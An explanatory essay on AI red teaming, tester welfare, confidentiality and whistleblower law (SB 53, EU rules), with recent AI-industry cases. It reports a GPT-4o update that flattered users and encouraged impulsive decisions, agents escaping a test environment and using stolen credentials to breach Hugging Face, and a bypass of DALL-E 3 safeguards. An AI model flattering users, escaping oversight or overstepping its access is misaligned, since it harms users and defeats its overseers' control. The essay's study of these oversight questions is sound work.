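A blue team can fairly be larger than the red team, since repairing a fault often takes more work than finding it, but the imbalance matters when the two sides disagree about whether a fault is serious. If all 23 people in the government project voted on a finding, the red team would need six engineers to vote against their own side to win. Seniority adds to the imbalance, because some engineers may influence whether a junior tester gets a permanent job. In the experiments by Wellman and colleagues, people also judged junior objectors somewhat more harshly than senior ones.

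The red teamer whose boss had hinted at letting the blue team win described feeling social pressure throughout the company's tests. The boss also implied that the red team should not be too harsh, and the blue team usually had more people. The tester later found a way to make up for the red team's small size. Testing required large amounts of convincing misinformation, which was scarce, so the tester used ChatGPT to rewrite each item in many versions. After colleagues adopted the method, the red team began to lead the exercises. Better tools may therefore give a small team more influence, but they would not stop a manager from pressing it to let the other team win.

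A more direct remedy would be to appoint a senior person to lead the red team and have that person report to somebody who is not responsible for the launch. Access to senior people still does not guarantee influence over them. In 2023, the head of Israel's devil's advocate unit had such access but could not change senior people's minds about Hamas.

### The strain of working with harmful material

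The work itself wears red teamers down, as does pressure from managers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red teaming with content moderation on social media. Moderators review disturbing posts that other people have made, while a red teamer may have to study how racists talk, pretend to be one, prompt the product to produce abuse, record the result and start again.

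Being good at red teaming can feel like a personal failing. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red teamer who suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They warn of moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own moral code. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which red teamers reported guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger, and the more skilled they were, the worse they felt about themselves.

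Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not fully protect people from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress, though less so when she communicated only by text. Stress during an experiment is much less serious than lasting illness, and red teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. The amount of harm probably depends on the material and on how long people work with it. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that little research exists on red teamers themselves.

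Most of the companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological support. One participant said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. At one company, managers gradually gave women the job of testing for AI-generated pornography after men complained about its effects or left. This gave the company testers who would put up with the work but did not make it less harmful. A female red teamer there said managers considered women more "stable".

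Pendse and colleagues propose remedies borrowed from other professions:

| Profession | What its members do | How a red team could adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Mark the end of a role and discuss with others how it felt | Use a separate account and chat program for testing, and hold a debriefing afterwards |
| Social workers | Handle a mixture of cases | Give testers varied projects |
| War photographers | Learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or feeling sick, and limit their exposure | Have each tester write down their signs and take a break when they appear |
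| Content moderators | Shrink images, turn off the sound and talk to colleagues | Do the same, and pay experienced moderators to offer support |

Nobody has yet shown that these practices help red teamers, and the evidence from content moderators is mixed. In one survey, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employers provided mental health services, but using the services was not linked to lower distress. The services may not have worked, or the people who used them may have been more distressed to begin with.

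Some moderators avoid counsellors because they fear that their employer will hear what they say. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend keeping whoever provides the support clearly separate from the company. Gillespie and colleagues list simpler measures, including warnings, breaks and the freedom to refuse a topic. They also mention monitoring testers' moods, but note that this can turn into surveillance. A company also shouldn't assume that all is well because nobody asks for help. The organisers of one public red-teaming event called it safe because no one had used the on-call therapists, but people may have been too embarrassed to do so.

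Strain can also reduce what a red team finds. A tester who dreads a subject may stop at the first bad answer instead of looking for the cause, and one who resigns takes their experience with them. Pendse and colleagues suggest telling red teamers which safety features resulted from their work. This takes almost no effort, and it could ease the sense of pointlessness that adds to their distress and give them a reason to report the next problem.

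### Insecure contracts and secrecy agreements

Many red teamers are not employees of the company whose product they test. Gillespie and colleagues describe a shift towards outside suppliers, often overseas, and note that some companies reward outside experts with job opportunities or free use of their software instead of money. Hiring people for single projects lets a company find testers with varied backgrounds. But these testers often have no health insurance through their work, and a company that dislikes their findings can decline to hire them again.

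An outside firm is independent of the developers but depends on its client for income. Both participants who described pressure to let the blue team win worked for firms that sell red teaming. If the retailer hired such a firm, it could reduce this pressure by paying the whole fee regardless of the findings and having someone other than the head of recruitment choose the firm.

Most red teamers also have to keep their findings confidential. This makes sense for security flaws, because publishing one before it is fixed would help attackers. The reason is weaker for ethical findings, since an attacker gains nothing from learning that a screening tool rejects qualified women. A broadly worded confidentiality agreement can cover both kinds of finding, and a contractor who cannot afford a lawyer will probably treat everything as secret.

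Secrecy also isolates testers from people who might tell them that their worries are reasonable. Pendse and colleagues argue that confidentiality agreements may not cover a tester's own emotional experience, so red teamers from different companies could meet to discuss the strain without revealing any flaws. They suggest a professional association modelled on the American actors' union, which could negotiate time for debriefing and help contractors get health insurance. Since contractors can't be sure that their agreements allow such conversations, a company that wants its testers to support one another should say in the contract what they are free to discuss.

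### A warning that OpenAI heard and outweighed

Red teamers can raise a concern without being punished for it and still be overruled. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, all in normal use, without any attack. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

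The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before the release, the company had several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour | Results generally looked good. |
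| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version. |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. |
| A specific test for flattery | None existed, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update, mainly because users had responded well. Within days it began to restore the earlier version, and it later called the launch the wrong decision.

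The favourable trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people often enjoy flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 updates make a model too flattering, and that users like 90 of those 100 and 630 of the other 900. Of the 720 updates that users like, 90 are too flattering, which is 12.5%, compared with 10% of all updates. In this example, a good trial should make the company slightly more suspicious of an update.

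Now suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates that users like and 10% of the other updates that users like. They would feel uneasy about 54 flattering updates and 63 others, so an update that users like but testers feel uneasy about has about a 46% chance of being too flattering. The testers' unease would be far stronger evidence than the trial, even though the trial produced neat figures and the testers could not say exactly what was wrong.

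Real testers may raise false alarms more often than this, and a company that stopped for every uneasy feeling might never release anything. But a worry too vague to justify cancelling a product is still a good reason to look more closely, and OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to write a test for flattery.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, develop tests for flattery, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. The first promise matters most here because it allows a tester's judgment to outweigh favourable figures, but it will help only if whoever decides on the launch is willing to apply it.

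OpenAI gave this account of its own mistake after the public had noticed it, but it had little reason to invent the admission that its testers had been right. Nothing in the account suggests that the testers were afraid to speak. More psychological safety might have brought out more details, but their main difficulty was that the company trusted numbers more than their judgment.

### Complaints from inside AI companies in autumn 2026

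David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches. The essay criticises the company's culture more than any gap in its rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson describing former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. But Robinson wrote that OpenAI fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

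Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As evidence that OpenAI needs this, Robinson cites the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security on its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

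Someone who has worked on 12 launches is well placed to judge whether the company rushes them, but this is one person's view, and the quoted passages do not describe a particular red-team finding that managers ignored. In the same week, Constantin reports, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so a company that generally rushes can still stop when a test gives a clear result. Risks that no test measures clearly, as with flattery in 2025, are the most likely to be set aside to meet a deadline.

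Seven weeks later, the news site Axios reported a wider disagreement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

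OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security work. Anthropic also said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That is a fair response to employees who would be satisfied if the models were not released, since a company's own staff can misuse a model or lose control of it.

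The people Mills quotes are anonymous, and the most worried employees may have been the most willing to talk to a journalist. Their fears are also mostly about what executives will do, so nobody can yet say whether they are right. Leaders of both companies have publicly expressed similar worries about the pace of development, and the disagreement is largely about whether those leaders will act on them when doing so becomes expensive. These employees seem to have opportunities to discuss the risks at work, but they lack a reason to trust the decision. Executives could give them one by committing in advance to which test results would stop a launch.

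### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Companies often mention red teaming when they announce a new model. Feffer and Sinha warn of "security theater", partly because exercises called red teaming differed widely in their purpose, in what the testers examined and in what happened to the results. Without common standards for reporting, readers can learn very little about a product from a company's announcement that it has been red-teamed.

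Ren and colleagues cite research on organisations that describes "decoupling", in which an organisation's activities drift away from their stated purpose. A company may adopt a policy and not follow it, or its employees may follow the policy carefully even though it does little to achieve its purpose. For example, a team might check thousands of keywords while the worst harms involve none of them. This second kind is harder to notice because everyone involved is working hard. Gillespie and colleagues add that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find are ever fixed.

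The best answer to the charge is that an imperfect test is still useful if a bad result can change what the company does. Shelving Astra was costly, and a company that wanted only a show would have had no reason to do it. Companies also have commercial reasons to want real findings, since business customers will not pay for a chatbot that invents answers. Feffer and Sinha accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and object mainly to what companies and governments claim for it.

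The commercial argument works better for some risks than for others. Customers will complain about a chatbot that gets its facts wrong, so its developer has a reason to find the errors first. The women the retailer's tool rejects are not its customers and may never learn that it exists. The retailer therefore has much less commercial reason to look for harm to them, or to act on what its red team finds.

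Outsiders who see a clean report also need to know whether they would have heard about a bad result. Suppose 30 out of 100 products have a serious ethical fault, and a red team that is free to report finds 24 of them. The other 76 products get a clean report, and only six of those, or 8%, have a fault. Now suppose managers suppress 18 of the 24 findings, so that those products get clean reports too. Of the 94 products with clean reports, 24, or 26%, now have a fault. Someone who knew nothing about the tests would have estimated 30%, so a clean report barely lowers the estimate, even though the red team did its work equally well in both cases.

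Companies have little incentive to publish bad red-team results, because they would look worse than competitors who said nothing. Governments could require them to disclose the results. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of AI models that posed a serious risk to national security or public health to share the results of all their red-team safety tests with the government, but the order has since been revoked.

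A company could answer much of the criticism without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Before the tests, it could publish what the red team will examine and which results would delay the launch. Afterwards, it could publish how many findings it fixed, how many it chose not to fix and who made those decisions. The retailer would then have to tell applicants that it had launched the tool with a known gap between men and women, or explain how it had closed the gap.

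## Protection from retaliation: company channels, law and recent dismissals

Psychological safety exists within a team, so it does not help someone whose own team or manager has turned hostile. That person needs another place to report a concern, and the employer needs a reason not to punish them for reporting it. AI companies have set up reporting channels and lawmakers have begun to penalise retaliation, but these channels and laws exclude many of the people who notice ethical risks and many of the risks they notice.

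### Where a concern can go

| Route | Who learns the person's name | Who must answer | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, and anyone the manager consults | The manager, if anyone | The manager may have approved the thing in question. |
| Separate reporting line, such as a compliance office | The compliance officer, then often the investigators | The officer, if company policy requires it | The officer may work for the executive who wants the launch. |
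| Anonymous channel | Nobody, unless the details give the person away | Whoever runs the channel | In a small team, people can guess. Investigators may struggle to ask follow-up questions. |
| Board | The directors, and perhaps executives they consult | Usually nobody | Directors get most of their information from executives, who may see the report as disloyal. |
| Regulator | Officials, who may have to keep it confidential | Officials, though often they need not act | The regulator may have no power over a lawful product. |
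| Press | The journalist, who may promise secrecy | Nobody | The company may search for the source, and the law seldom protects them. |

Most people start with their manager, who can often fix a small problem the same day. But telling a manager first makes it harder to stay anonymous later. Suppose the retailer's engineer anonymously reports the low scores for people with career breaks, and only four employees could have seen those scores. A manager guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time. If the engineer had already mentioned the scores at a meeting, the manager might consider the engineer five times as likely as each of the others to have sent the report. The chance of a correct guess would then be 5 / (5 + 3), or about 63%.

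Going to the board can also be risky. In 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had given board members a memo criticising the company's security. He claims the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

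A regulator is independent of the company but may have little power to act. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, employees can report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law.

### How a private channel changes a discussion

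The design of a channel can affect people who never use it. Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer (2016), in *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups*, ran five experiments on groups in which one member held a different view from the majority. Some groups could talk only in the open, while in others members could also message each other without the rest of the group knowing.

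In the first four experiments, each participant belonged to the majority, and a computer played the other members. The dissenter mentioned a fact the participant had not seen, and the researchers rated how curious the participant's reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, with 85 students, replies averaged 2.17 when private messages were possible and 1.25 when they were not. Only two people sent a private message, so being able to send one seems to have mattered more than doing so.

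The second experiment found the strongest effect when the fact was new and came from the dissenter. In the third, members of the majority felt less powerful when others could talk behind their backs, and people who felt less powerful paid more attention to the dissenter, which may explain the effect.

The fourth study, with 153 people recruited online, varied whether participants expected the others to use the private channel. Curiosity averaged 2.93 among those who expected it, 2.09 among those who did not, and 1.93 among those with no channel. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the channel had no detectable effect on curiosity when participants did not expect others to use it.

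The fifth experiment used 50 teams of real people, usually four to a team, who had to rank three companies as investments. The dissenter had all the facts needed to rank them correctly. When private messages were available, the majority asked an average of 6.4 questions about the dissenter's preferred company and about who had which information, compared with 2.9 when they weren't. The teams' decisions scored an average of 2.7 out of 6 with private messages and 1.7 without them.

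Even the better teams were far from the right answer. Most of the improvement came from teams that communicated by email, whose score rose from 0.9 to 2.7. The score of teams using live chat rose from 2.5 to 2.7, though the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant. Teams that reached no agreement scored zero, so part of the gain may have come from more teams agreeing on any answer at all.

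Swaab and colleagues correctly predicted that dissenters would not share more of their information when they could send private messages. The channel did change how the majority listened. A hotline may work similarly, by making managers more attentive to objections raised openly because they know the objector could go elsewhere. This is a guess, since the participants had no bosses and were not reporting misconduct. If it is right, a company should publish how many reports its channel receives, so that managers know people use it.

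### What companies have promised

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It prohibits retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline alongside the usual routes through managers and the legal department, and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy published the same month, staff could anonymously report a breach of that policy to the officer in charge of it, and a report about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and Google rely largely on general codes of conduct, which prohibit retaliation and offer ethics hotlines but were not written for AI.

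OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of concern, while Anthropic's was clearer on who handles a complaint about the person in charge. Anthropic's procedure dealt with breaches of a policy on catastrophic risk, so it would have been of little use to an employee who thought a product was unfair even though it broke no rule.

Companies wrote some of these promises under pressure. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, putting almost $2 million in shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced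 them. They also said whistleblower laws were no help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large.

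The retaliation section, as published by FindLaw, protects a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to be right. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem; the section does not list the press or outside safety groups.

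Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definitions. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it much more narrowly. A catastrophic risk has to meet two tests:

- A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.
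- The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice were likely to kill 200 people over a year. This risk would fail both tests, because the deaths would not come from one incident and bad advice is not on the list.

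Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Whoever files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for those whom the report accuses. The updates could ease the sense that reporting is futile as well as the fear of doing it, since someone who hears nothing for a year will probably conclude that nobody read the report.

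Anyone with a good-faith belief can use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI notes that an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this section if the company discovered their name and punished them.

The law makes retaliation easier to prove in court. Suppose a safety tester at a frontier developer warns a manager that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company fires the tester a month later for breaking a rule on laptops. The tester first has to show that the warning was probably a contributing factor in the firing. The company then has to prove, by the more demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the tester anyway. It could do so by showing that it had fired other people for the same offence, but it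 would probably lose if it had only ever reprimanded people for it.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit is a bigger threat because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to do red teaming. LawAI adds that outside firms that evaluate models aren't protected either. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to the government or a superior. SB 53 indirectly widened that protection by making more conduct illegal, such as a large developer making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. On paper, any employee can now safely report such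 a statement.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, job applicants and trainees as well as employees, and, according to LawAI, family members. Employers with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to the authorities. The directive protects them if they go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger.

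From 2 August 2026, the AI Act applies these protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but the breach must have happened or be likely. The duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools do not apply yet, so an engineer at a European retailer who reported that such a tool had never been tested for bias would not be reporting a breach of those duties. A researcher employed in San Francisco would probably have to rely on Californian or federal law.

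The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues favour this approach because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of victims. The amendment would also cover contractors. A draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

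All of these were still proposals in August 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the following month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a bill could remove SB 53's protections, so Californian employees would need to check whether it replaced them.

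### Harms that are legal and not catastrophic

The table gives a rough reading of how the laws now in force would treat someone who reported five concerns to the authorities.

| Concern | SB 53's catastrophic-risk protection | California's general law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer's hiring tool rejects qualified women more often. | No | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes that this is illegal discrimination | Doubtful until the duties for high-risk systems apply |
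| A lender's chatbot steers people in debt towards expensive but legal loans. | No | No | No, unless it breaks a rule on consumer protection or lending |
| A chatbot flatters users and encourages impulsive decisions. | No | Probably not | Only if it amounts to manipulation banned by the AI Act |
| A frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. | Yes, for covered employees | Only if the company is also breaking a law | Yes, if the company is breaching its duties for the most capable models |
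| A large developer misstates how it manages catastrophic risk. | Only if the danger itself qualifies | Yes | Possibly, if it misleads the EU's AI regulators |

The second and third rows are typical of ethical risks. A product can legally wrong people a little at a time, and an employee who objects is then protected only by the company's own policy. Even the federal bill's standard would not protect the lender's employee, because an expensive loan is not a danger to public safety.

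Lawmakers have a reason to limit which concerns the law protects. If it protected every claim that a product was unethical, an employer could hardly dismiss anyone who had ever criticised its plans, and courts would have to decide whether the lender's loans were wrong. But a law could protect the act of raising an ethical concern internally without requiring a court to decide whether the concern was correct. Companies can already offer that protection by contract, which would be more useful to the lender's employee than SB 53.

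### Two earlier cases

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper about the risks of large language models. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and offered to agree a leaving date if Google refused them. Google replied that it accepted the resignation immediately, and cited an email in which Gebru had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says this was a dismissal. Google's head of AI said the paper had arrived too late for proper review and ignored relevant research. A law like SB 53 would not have covered the paper, because the issues it raised were neither illegal nor close to catastrophic.

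Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tried more of the routes. In December 2023 Jones found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and told Microsoft, which referred the matter to OpenAI. Jones then published an open letter on LinkedIn, but took it down when Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal. In March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, warning that Microsoft's own image generator, which used the same model, produced violent and sexualised pictures even from harmless prompts. Microsoft replied that it had proper internal channels for such reports and appreciated employees' efforts to test its products. OpenAI said the technique Jones had reported did not bypass its safety systems. Press coverage seems to have got the quickest result. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts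 after journalists reported the warnings, about three months after Jones first raised concerns internally.

### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

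The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

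On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter and their posts on social media give these accounts:

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR. It gave this reason verbally, not in writing. | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Korbak tried to follow the policies as they then stood. |
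| Wang | OpenAI said that Wang had accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when Wang asked. Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
| Balesni | Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. | Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, had discussed this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. |

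A model is monitorable if people can follow its reasoning well enough to notice when something is going wrong. On 1 September The Information had published an article about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. The three deny leaking that story and say they had no motive, because it damaged their own work. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals. They had heard rumours about a memo shared at board level, but OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

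OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not disclose them. It also did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

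The main dispute is over whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues describe the investigation as unprecedented and write that "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI calls the policies clear. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no clear rule about what employees working with an auditor may tell the auditor. OpenAI's phrase about mishandling information also seems to cover very different acts, from opening an email to communicating with an outside investigator. Outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment fitted the acts without knowing what the three shared or opened.

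The researchers' denial has limits too. They write that they do not believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, but OpenAI may reasonably have thought they did. Both sides are also defending their reputations.

SB 53 might help safety researchers at OpenAI less than one would expect, even though they are close to the kind of people it was meant to protect. METR is neither a government authority nor anyone's superior at OpenAI, so telling METR about a danger would not by itself be a protected disclosure. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives have a better chance of qualifying, because the law covers warnings to someone with authority over the employee. Balesni would still have to show that those discussions concerned a specific and substantial catastrophic danger and contributed to the dismissal. Wang's published account of the email does not describe a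 warning.

### How one dismissal affects the people who stay

Korbak and colleagues argue that if people can now be dismissed for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Wang told those who remained, "you could be next, without being told why."

The damage depends heavily on whether colleagues can tell what the person did. Suppose 100 employees each have a concern. Twenty will raise it only if they think the chance of punishment is below 5%, 30 only if they think it is below 10%, and another 30 only if they think it is below 20%. The other 20 will speak whatever the risk. At first everyone thinks the chance is 4%, so all 100 speak.

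The company then fires someone. If it explains that the person sold customer data, the other 99 know that the firing has nothing to do with them and go on as before. If it says only that the person mishandled information, people who have ever discussed their work with an outsider may wonder whether they could be fired too. If everyone's estimate rose to 12%, half of the original 100 would no longer speak up. The company might mistake the drop in complaints for an improvement.

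These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a measurement of how OpenAI's staff reacted. The claim that people became afraid comes mainly from the three who lost their jobs.

A dismissal can frighten people even if the employer had a good reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the decision was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this itself sends a message to her former colleagues. But if the company's account is true, it could not have kept her on just because she had recently criticised a launch. Otherwise, any employee facing an investigation could protect themselves by raising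 a concern.

Under SB 53, an employee can ask a court to halt a punishment before the case is decided, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The court's order cannot stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

Acting as a group can reduce the risk to each person. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition on the pace of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. A company could hardly fire all of them, and a manager who punished only one would have to justify singling that person out. But a petition suits a concern that many people share, so it would not have helped the retailer's engineer, who was the only one to notice the low scores.

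### What an employer may keep secret

A company that builds powerful AI has good reasons to control information. A leaked description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker, and documents about a model's design could help a less careful competitor. Customers and colleagues are entitled to privacy, as are executives whose emails reach someone else. Outside evaluators depend on this control too, because a company that cannot trust its staff with sensitive material will probably share less with evaluators.

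These reasons are weaker for ethical findings, such as the gap in the retailer's pass rates. A rule that keeps such a finding as secret as a server password protects the company's reputation but harms the applicants.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also want it to keep chief executive Sam Altman's promise of 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Clear rules are more urgent because of this promise, since many more staff would talk to outsiders every day if OpenAI keeps it.

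Such rules can be short. The retailer could let staff send the tool's developer any test result that does not identify applicants, and name one person who must answer requests to share anything else within two working days. It could also promise never to punish an employee for sharing anything that person had approved. The engineer would then know what was allowed, and the retailer would have a much stronger case against anyone who broke the rules.

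An employer may also have to keep its reasons for a dismissal private, to protect the employee or a colleague who complained. It can still give the employee the reasons in writing and let them respond before the decision is final. Someone outside the management line, such as an independent director, could then check whether the company had treated similar conduct the same way when the person involved had never raised a concern. Staff would not learn the details, but they would know that someone other than the offended manager had reviewed the case.
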